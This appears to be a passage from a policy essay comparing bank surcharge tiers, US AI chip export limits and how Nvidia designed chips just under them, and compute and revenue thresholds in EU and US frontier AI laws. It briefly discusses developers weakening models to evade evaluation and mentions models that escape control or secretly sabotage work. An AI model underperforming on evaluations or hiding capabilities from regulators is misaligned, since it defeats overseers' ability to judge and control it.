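Bank indicators are also easier to check than AI abilities because they are mostly amounts of money in a bank's accounts and regulatory reports, which auditors and supervisors can compare with other records. However, the current indicators of cross-border activity leave out derivatives. The Federal Reserve warns that banks can use derivatives to lower these indicators without lowering their risk, and it proposes to close the gap. AI scores are much less certain. A 20-point band is about 6% of a bank's score of 330. A proportionally narrow band around GPT-5's AGI score of 57% would be about 3.5 points wide, so a grading disagreement of one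 point would put the system in a different band more than a quarter of the time.

Averaging works for banks because their business goes up and down during the year, but an AI model's capability usually doesn't. A developer that wanted to window-dress would submit a weaker version of the model or run it without some of its tools, and averaging a hundred tests of the weakened version would still understate what the full system can do. A regulator would do better to test the system that customers use, without announcing the date.

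Indexing is also harder to justify for AI. A bank's importance is relative, so it makes sense to compare it with the economy or other banks. An AI model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when rival models can do the same. If a law graded AI systems by their share of an industry total, as method 1 grades banks, every developer's systems could become more dangerous at the same rate and stay in the same band. Compute lines do need regular adjustment, but they have to fall as algorithms improve, whereas lines for banks need to rise as the economy grows.

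The two-year wait before a higher surcharge applies would also be too long for AI. A bank's score rarely changes much in two years, and the bank needs that time to raise capital. If AGI scores kept rising as fast as they did from GPT-4 to GPT-5, they would rise by about 25 points before the new duty began.

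## Chip export limits and the chips designed to fall just under them

Banks near a line mostly shrank for a short time each year, whereas chip makers responded to American export limits by designing products that met each limit but still performed well in ways the limit did not measure. The US government has set new limits on AI chips for China four times since 2022, so the record shows both how fast a company can adapt and how a regulator reacts. The limits apply to a chip's physical properties, not to a composite score or to what an AI model can do.

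### Two conditions, and chips that missed one of them

The first limits date from October 2022. They come from the Commerce Department's export control agency and appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A seller needed a licence for China if a chip met both of these conditions:

- it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips
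- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800

A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second is exactly at the second limit. The bureau would refuse most licences, so companies effectively could not sell chips above the line in China.

Because the rule required both conditions, a seller could avoid it by missing either one. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 on the arithmetic measure and exchanged exactly 600 gigabytes a second. By early November 2022, about a month after the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but exchanged only 400. The government had warned Nvidia and its rival AMD before the rule, sending them notices in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*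 (2022).

The H800, a version of the newer H100, followed in March 2023. It exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900 but kept the H100's speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses. That speed was more than three times the limit.

Slower connections between chips slow training somewhat, because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip that is waiting for data does no work. But engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its near-frontier V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published a year after the first rule, states that some chips outside the original limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

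### Performance density and a band for notices

The 2023 rule dropped the condition on data exchange, so slowing a chip's connections no longer helped. It graded chips by two numbers instead:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that a chip can do at its theoretical peak. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Die area includes only the silicon area of processing circuits with modern, non-planar transistors.

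The H800 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its silicon measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4.

The bureau added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were equally powerful together. For data-centre chips going to China, the two numbers produced these bands:

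| TPP | Performance density | What the seller needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | advance notice |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | advance notice |
| all other chips | | nothing under this rule |

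Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt below a TPP of 4,800, and above it exporters only had to notify the bureau. The bureau wanted to avoid restricting more and more consumer chips as they got faster. But this meant that exporters could have different duties for two equally powerful chips because companies marketed them differently.

The notice worked more like a quick licence application than a report. A seller with a purchase order had to notify the bureau before the first shipment and wait 25 days while several agencies reviewed the sale. The seller could ship the whole order under this route only if no agency objected. Sales to military users were excluded from the start. Sellers to many other countries could ship the same chips without notice, and in April 2024 the bureau added a separate exception for these sales. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections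 Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024) describes that exception as a companion to the notice route.

### The H20, just under the notice line

Press reports about Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, appeared in November 2023, within weeks of the new rule, and customers could order it in early 2024. Nvidia developed it to comply with the Biden administration's rules (Fortune, 2025).

By its widely reported specifications, the H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, only 1.3% below the line at 2,400. Its density is 2.9, below the line at 3.2, because it uses the same large piece of silicon as the H800. Nvidia could therefore sell it without even giving notice.

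The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but Nvidia restored the full connection speed of 900 gigabytes a second, which the rule no longer limited. The H20 also has faster memory, reading about 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with about 3,350 for the standard H100. Memory speed matters most when people use a finished model. To write each word or part of a word, the chip has to read much of the model from memory, and that often takes longer than the arithmetic. An H20 is therefore a poor substitute for an H100 in training but can be a good one for answering users. Memory speed, which the rule did not measure, became more valuable as companies moved to reasoning models, because these write much more text for each question.

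The notice band seems to have halved the arithmetic speed of the best chip that Nvidia sold freely in China. Without the band, Nvidia could have sold a chip on the same silicon with a TPP just under 4,800. The density measure would not have prevented this, because the chip's density would have been 5.90, just below the licence line of 5.92.

However, the band achieved this by deterring Nvidia from designing chips that fell within it, and officials received no notices about the H20. A duty only to inform officials would have given Nvidia little reason to avoid the band. But officials could also block a sale, so a seller that expected a refusal faced almost the same jump in restrictions as under a licence requirement.

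It is hard to tell how the band worked for other chips because outsiders can't easily see how many sellers gave notice or how often officials objected. The law generally requires the Bureau of Industry and Security to keep licensing information confidential unless it decides that publication is in the national interest.

The density measure made the permitted performance more expensive. At the H800's density, a chip with the H20's TPP would need only about 122 square millimetres of silicon. To stay below a density of 3.2, it needs at least 740, about six times as much. Chinese customers still got their arithmetic, but Nvidia had to use far more silicon to supply it. (The cost of a finished chip rises by less than six times, because memory and assembly are a large part of it.)

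Small chips remained a partial way around the rule, since the density limit didn't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. A buyer would need to connect ten chips just under that threshold to match one H800.

### A licence requirement for one product

On April 9, 2025, nearly 18 months after the second rule, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a filing that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its connections to other chips), or a combination of the two. The government had added a limit on memory bandwidth, which the H20 had improved, and restored the limit on interconnect bandwidth that it had dropped in 2023.

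The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This was plausible because a limit on each chip doesn't limit the number of chips in a building. A separate rule restricted the use of chips in large supercomputers, but a group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* claimed that Tencent had very likely broken it by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The group thought DeepSeek's supercomputer for V3 was probably in breach too. These were outsiders' allegations, but they show how much harder it is to check how many chips a facility uses than to check one chip's specification.

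The requirement took effect quickly, and Nvidia first expected it to cost up to $5.5 billion in unsold chips and orders already placed with suppliers. The following month, Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion, along with $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter. A product just under a limit can therefore earn a lot, but its maker risks being left with unsold stock if the regulator changes the limit. That risk probably discourages some such designs, although Nvidia still built the H20 after losing the market for the A800 and H800.

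In both rounds, Nvidia had a new design within weeks, and the government took a year or more to respond. Acting faster also has drawbacks. A bank can have two years to prepare for a higher surcharge, but the bureau explained in 2023 that even a six-month delay to its first rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Sudden changes prevent stockpiling but make it harder for companies to plan.

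The government eased its position on the H20 within months and began to grant licences in August 2025. In December it eased the export limits much further.

### H200-class chips in 2026

According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD the MI325X, to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is more than six times the H20's.

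The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. Officials now review licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. They still normally refuse applications for chips above either limit. The notice band remains, so the scheme has four levels: no duty, notice, case-by-case licence review, and likely refusal.

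Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for the MI325X. The MI325X is only 1% below the new line, but AMD designed it long before the line existed, and the bureau names it as an example of what the line should allow. A chip just under a line is evidence that its maker held back performance only if the line came first, as it did for the H20.

The conditions for a licence make it difficult to design another chip for China alone. According to the rule's summary, the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Exports of a chip to China also can't exceed half the number American customers have received, so the limit is zero for a chip with no American customers. Sellers must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample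 from every shipment.

Unlike the earlier limits, the cap lets officials tighten the rules gradually, since they could lower it from 50% to 45% without banning any product. They could also change the 25% charge in small steps. The charge is now a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). But neither measure gets stricter as a chip's performance increases, so neither removes the jump at a TPP of 21,000.

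The policy has led to fewer sales than its conditions allow. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on November 17, without giving a reason, that these shipments had stopped.

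Beijing's own restrictions probably explain part of the low sales. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters report, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. The low sales are therefore weak evidence about whether the American limits were well designed.

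Renting chips abroad is another way around export limits. On November 16 the Trump administration moved to restrict sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Chips have specifications, models have test results

A chip's designers choose its specification and know the result before production starts. The 2022 and 2023 rules relied on this by using the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Nvidia could therefore confidently aim 1.3% below a limit. A model developer learns its model's score only after training and testing, so it would have to leave a wider gap.

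Nvidia made the A800 by restricting one function of an existing chip, and a similar method would be more practical for a model developer. The developer could train the strongest model it can, release a weakened version and keep the full one for its own use.

Nvidia also lost unusually little by weakening its chips, because export limits apply only to certain destinations. It could sell the full H100 in America and the H800 in China. If a law covered every release of a model, a developer that weakened its model would lose sales everywhere, so developers should do this less often. If the law applied in only one country, developers would be in much the same position as Nvidia and could sell a weaker product just in that market.

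A composite score of ten abilities leaves fewer gaps than two numbers on a data sheet, but it still leaves some. A developer could keep its AGI score at 79 while turning its model into an expert virologist, because specialist skill earns no extra points. Nvidia did something similar when it kept the H20's TPP under 2,400 and gave it faster memory. If regulators added a test for each such skill after a product appeared, they would repeat the government's delay with the H20. The 2026 chip rule suggests a partial remedy for weakened versions, which is to compare the product under review with the one the company sells elsewhere. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to submit the strongest version they use or sell anywhere.

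## Frontier AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois

Unlike a chip maker, a model developer can't aim precisely at a level of capability, but it knows in advance roughly how much compute it will use. Four recent laws use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act has two, while the laws in California, New York and Illinois each combine one with a threshold for the developer's annual revenue. None of the four laws grades models by a composite score or bans a model for being too capable.

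| Law | Line | Duties added at the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP (guideline value) | technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | notifying the European Commission, testing the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity |
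| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | a short public report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | a published risk framework that the developer must follow, summaries of risk assessments, regular reports on internal use, an anonymous channel for staff |
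| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours and no whistleblower section |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | as in California without the staff channel, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours |
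| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | as in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement, a fee and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit |

The European duties for these models began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

### The argument over tiers in 2023

The AI Act began as a product-safety law whose duties depended on how people used a system, for example in hiring or medicine. That approach didn't suit models like GPT-4 well, because one model can serve thousands of uses. In the final negotiations in autumn 2023, the EU's institutions considered separate tiers for *foundation models*, which developers train on broad data and other companies adapt to many tasks.

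The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed three tiers of duties for AI providers. The lightest duties would have applied to more than 400 providers of generative AI, heavier ones to about 14 providers of general-purpose models, and the full set to about ten providers of cutting-edge models. The think tank wanted to grade models by the generality of their capabilities, which is close to what the AGI score measures, and claimed that generality predicts risk "quite well". It suggested using training compute as a stand-in until someone developed a better measure.

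Google took nearly the opposite view in an October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It wanted the Act to cover general models only when someone used them in a high-risk application, and to leave the most advanced ones to a code of practice. Google objected to classifying models by compute because two models can use the same amount while only one gets careful safety testing. Better algorithms also achieve the same performance with less compute, and a small model can learn to imitate a large one. Google also rejected classifying models by number of users, because a few users in critical jobs can do more damage than millions who use a model for trivial tasks.

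If the Act had to have another tier, Google preferred to define it by performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. This was the closest anyone in the dispute came to proposing a line based on a capability score. But Google conceded that such tests were not yet well established and that capability is not the same as risk. It also wanted voluntary codes to settle the details. Google would probably have been in any top tier, so it had an interest in light duties, but its criticism of compute does not depend on that interest.

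Rishi Bommasani of Stanford CRFM, a research centre on foundation models, made much the same criticism in *Drawing Lines* (2023). He compared four ways to define tiers:

- *The developer's size.* He firmly rejected this, because start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic had built some of the most influential models, while many large companies trained only narrow ones.
- *Training compute.* Developers can measure it and estimate it before training. But nobody had shown that it predicts results on risk tests, let alone effects on society. A single line also suits different kinds of model badly, since image generators need far less compute than language models.
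- *Test results.* He considered these promising but immature.
- *Demonstrated impact.* He preferred this in principle and cited the EU's rules for online platforms, which are strictest for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A model's impact appears only after release, when it is too late to change how the developer trained the model. A criterion based on impact would also miss a model that a company uses only internally. Bommasani acknowledged the timing problem and added that nobody was tracking which applications relied on which models.

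Under the final Act, a model trained with enough compute is presumed to be in the top tier, and officials can also consider test results and the number of users.

### Two compute lines in the European Union

The lower line determines which models count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these are normally models that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission's draft guidelines proposed 10^22 FLOP, as Freshfields notes, so the final threshold exempts more small models.

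The 10^23 FLOP line is only a guideline. A speech transcription model is too narrow to count however much compute it took, while a model below the line can count if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. Providers of open-source models can skip some of the documentation unless the model is in the top tier.

Some proposals would impose heavier duties at this level. A European provider that trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP mostly has to write documents, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would prohibit the training run.

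The upper line concerns *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must test it, reduce the risks and protect it from theft. GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, would be over this line but far below the American one. Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

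The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice therefore assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be in the top tier. This definition makes the tier partly relative, like the international score for banks, so a model could drop out of it without becoming less capable. The compute line is fixed, so more companies will cross it as chips get cheaper, including some well behind the frontier. The Commission can amend the line to account for this.

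### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model is an exception, for example because the training was inefficient and the model lags well behind the best ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the top tier.

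The Commission can also *designate* a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria it should consider, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include compute, the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask for a new assessment six months after a designation.

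These powers soften the line without adding a band. Each model still has either all of the systemic-risk duties or none of them, but a developer near the line can't be sure which. Let J be the cost of the duties, p the chance that the Commission designates a model just below the line, and r the chance that it accepts a rebuttal for a model just above. The expected jump is then

expected jump = (1 − r − p) × J.

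Suppose the duties cost €5 million, p is 20% and r is 10%. With a strict line, the developer could save €5 million by staying just below it. Here it would save €3.5 million on average, so it has less reason to stay below the line.

The effect depends on the Commission using its powers. If developers expect it never to designate a model or accept a rebuttal, p and r are both zero and the line is as sharp as before. But a model deliberately kept at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would be nearly as capable as one just over the line, so it would be an obvious candidate for designation. The chance of designation should therefore be highest for models whose developers are most likely to have limited compute to stay under the line.

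This approach creates uncertainty. A company just below the line may have to plan for duties that never come, and it may suspect favouritism if the Commission designates its model but not a rival's. With five narrow bands, it could predict its compliance costs. Unlike compute bands, however, designation lets officials impose duties on a small specialist model, provided it is general enough to count as general-purpose.

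### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. If they all became providers, a firm that spent a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning would have to document a model it did not build. Under the Commission's solution, described in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, this means the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

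For a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the modification threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and it applies only to other companies that modify the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider is part of the same model's life and never creates a new model.

If the original developer doesn't publish its training compute, the modifier can't calculate a third of it and instead uses a third of the Act's own thresholds. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents these values as the general rule, but Slaughter and May describe them as a fallback.) For the model in the example, the fallback is about 90 times lower than the threshold based on its actual compute, so a modifier could become a provider only because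 the original developer didn't publish that figure.

Anyone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model enough to cross the threshold has to document only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, they must meet all of the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission.

The rule may miss the modifications that matter most. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, or train it to give better help with a dangerous task, using far less than a third of the original compute. Bommasani pointed out in 2023 that some techniques change a model's behaviour a lot while using very little compute. The one-third threshold is only a guide, so the Commission could in theory still find such a change significant, but a modifier who wanted to avoid attention would be easy to overlook.

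### Two steps in three American states

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a *frontier developer*. That threshold is about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting one training run into several. However, a small model trained to imitate a frontier model might not count as one, because the definition doesn't mention the compute used on the larger model.

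The duties at this first step are modest. The report that accompanies a new model must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

A frontier developer becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Large developers also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model,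 and normally send the state a summary about internal use every three months.

Only large developers face the law's civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law, but the state could not fine it under this provision. Its employees could still sue over retaliation.

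New York's law is now nearly the same as California's. The original RAISE Act identified large developers by compute, but the state replaced this test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.

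New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) forbids large frontier developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the bill sets no safety test for accepting it. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Large developers also pay the running costs of the office that administers the Act.

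Illinois went further by requiring independent audits, and was the first state to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has followed the law, including its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. An earlier version of California's bill would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, to give auditors time to prepare, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law does not require them.

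Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that a company that becomes a large developer after 2028 has a 90-day grace period before the audit duty begins. That is much shorter than the two years a bank can have before a higher surcharge applies.

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is in the EU's top tier but triggers no duties under the three state laws, however rich its developer is. Above 10^26 FLOP, the step up to the states' heavier duties depends on the developer's revenue, not on the model. A well-funded laboratory with no product could therefore train the most capable model in existence and have only the light duties. If it never released the model, it would not have to publish the short report either.

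The California Legislature knowingly accepted this risk. In its findings, it says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but warns that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

### One made-up developer at each line

In this example, a hypothetical American company plans to sell a language model worldwide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate implies that 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, so at the same price 10^25 would cost $10 million and 10^26 $100 million. The other costs below are made up.

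A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^23, probably has no duties there as a model provider. With 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, it has to write the documentation, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. If this costs $100,000, it roughly doubles the cost of the training run. The company could easily train a little less, but the Commission might still decide that the model is general-purpose.

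The company plans to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and considers stopping at 9.9 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 line. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the smaller run puts the model about two months behind. If that delay costs the company €4 million in sales and the systemic-risk duties cost €5 million, stopping below a strict line leaves it €1 million better off. With the chances of designation and rebuttal assumed earlier, the expected saving on duties falls to €3.5 million, so the company does better to cross. If it had planned to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, stopping below the line would put it a year behind, and it would be much less tempted to do so.

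The company now earns $200 million a year. If it trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the 10^26 threshold, it has no duties under the three state laws. If it uses 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, it has to publish the short report, report incidents and, in California and Illinois, inform staff of their rights. It probably publishes most of this information anyway, so weakening a $110 million model to avoid the work would make no sense. Its European duties are the same in both cases.

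Two years later, the company has only the light American duties if its revenue is $499 million, but at $501 million it needs a framework, quarterly summaries, New York's disclosure statement and the Illinois audit. If these cost $3 million a year and the company keeps half of each extra dollar as profit, staying below the $500 million threshold is worthwhile only if its revenue would otherwise be less than $6 million above it. A company growing from $400 million to $800 million would have to turn away $300 million of business to avoid $3 million in compliance costs.

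The company might still delay a few December invoices until January if it expects to finish the year with revenue just over $500 million. That would resemble the banks' window-dressing and would work for at most a year or two if the company kept growing. Splitting into two firms would not help, because the laws count the revenue of all companies under common control.

A developer's decision to stay under a compute line depends more on how much compute it needs to stay competitive than on the exact cost of the duties. Capability rises slowly with compute, so a developer that was going to exceed the line by 20% gives up little by staying under it, while one that needs ten times as much compute as the line allows gives up a great deal.

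### Why risks are continuous and lines are not

In 2025 a group of experts, with Bommasani among the lead writers, wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* at the governor's request. The report acknowledges that thresholds are discrete while the risks they stand for are continuous. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP is not noticeably more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^26, but a legislature that wants to exempt small developers has to set a cutoff somewhere.

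The experts advised against general thresholds based on properties of the developer. They found compute the most attractive measure of cost, preferably combined with other measures. California followed the advice to combine measures, but it paired compute with the developer's revenue. This combination avoids one of Bommasani's objections, since a large company that trains only narrow models stays outside the law. Another objection is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than $500 million, but it still applies to a new start-up with a very capable model and few customers.

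SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and to prefer ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether they are covered. Revenue meets all three criteria well, since accountants already audit it. Compute is predictable and fairly simple, but outsiders can usually only estimate it. The AGI score would do badly, because nobody knows it before training and graders disagree about it afterwards.

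The department can only recommend changes, so the lines will stay where they are unless the legislature acts. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, has proposed adjusting its bank scores by formula every year. Like the lines in the draft treaty, a fixed compute line becomes looser as algorithms improve. But it also covers more companies as compute gets cheaper, and it is hard to say which effect will matter more.

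Some duties could increase gradually above the line, even if the line itself is sharp. New York and Illinois charge large developers pro rata shares of the cost of administering the law. If the shares depended on compute or revenue, the fee could start near zero at the line and rise with them. Most of the other duties are harder to divide, because a company either publishes a framework or it doesn't. The three states keep these duties light, so the jump at the line is small, even though no official can waive it. The EU attaches heavier duties to its upper line but gives officials more discretion over who must meet them.

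### Has anyone stayed under a line on purpose?

There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has kept a model under a compute line, or its revenue under $500 million, to avoid legal duties. This lack of evidence is only a weak sign that it doesn't happen, because companies rarely publish their training compute, and too few models are near 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP for the kind of statistical test that Kleven and Waseem ran on Pakistani tax returns. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that file statements, but a company that stayed below the line would not be on them.

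A company may use less training compute for technical reasons, so a drop in compute proves nothing by itself. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. The likely reason is that OpenAI could get larger gains by giving a smaller model more of the later training that improves reasoning than by building a bigger model. GPT-5 was stronger overall, so ranking models by compute can give the wrong order even when they come from the same company.

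Developers have probably done little so far to limit their training compute to stay under the legal thresholds. The American duties are light, and the California Legislature notes that the major developers were already publishing risk frameworks voluntarily, so the law added less to their costs than its list of duties suggests. The leading companies also need far more compute than they could use while staying under any of the thresholds. Limiting compute seems more likely among smaller developers close to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, where the duties are heavier and a slightly smaller training run sacrifices little. It could also become more common if the states added heavier duties, as Illinois has begun to do with its audits.

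### Risk tiers that developers must define

A weakness of all four laws is that the same statutory duties apply to a model that barely crosses the highest threshold and to one that is far more capable. The laws leave developers to define finer tiers themselves.

In the EU, a provider can show that it meets the systemic-risk duties by signing the Code of Practice, published in final form in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", according to the Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

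The framework must define separate risk tiers for biological and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do. At least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer also explains which safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will reach the next one.

For example, a company could define a first cyber tier as finding simple flaws in software and a second as breaking into well-defended networks without help. If its model is in the first tier, the company has to describe the second and plan the safeguards for it in advance. Once a model reaches the second tier, the company needs a third, so it always has a written plan for a more dangerous model than its current one. This would help with the lack of preparation under a single AGI line.

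The three American laws permit multiple tiers but do not require them. Large developers must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A company that operates in both the EU and the US can write a single document for both. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template that draws on the Code and SB 53 and has a section for risk tiers. METR warns that it does not consider the template sufficient to reduce risks to an acceptable level.

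Separate tiers for each hazard avoid the main fault of a composite score, since a specialist virology model can be in a high biological tier even if it is weak at everything else. But the law has to cover the model first, and it may not cover a small specialist one. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also adjusts the amount of work to the risk. Signatories normally have to use methods that are at least state of the art, but they can use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out systemic risk.

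This approach is weak because the developer chooses where the tiers begin. A bank or chip maker has to change its business or product to stay under a line, while a developer can set its own line just above its latest model. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office can question a badly chosen tier. The American laws penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework, but they also let it change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On that wording, a company could raise a threshold, release a model the next day that would have exceeded the old threshold, and explain the change nearly a month later.

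## Developers' own safety levels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their own safety levels before any of these laws took effect. The three companies grade each hazard separately, and none attaches duties to a model's composite score, though one of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how fast such a score is rising. The duties are mostly promises, although California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework.

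| Company | Hazards | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | *High*: protection against theft and, for the first two hazards, safeguards before release | *Critical*: safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | chemical and biological weapons | known weapons: filters, access controls, protection against theft | new weapons: the same protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
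| Anthropic | automated AI research | none | security research, full monitoring of AI development, outside review |
| Google DeepMind | several kinds of misuse, AI research | *alert*: closer testing and a plan for safeguards | *critical capability level*: safeguards, and a safety case before release |

Anthropic also has a single line for models that could secretly sabotage sensitive work, where its main duty is to report on the risk.

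### High and Critical at OpenAI

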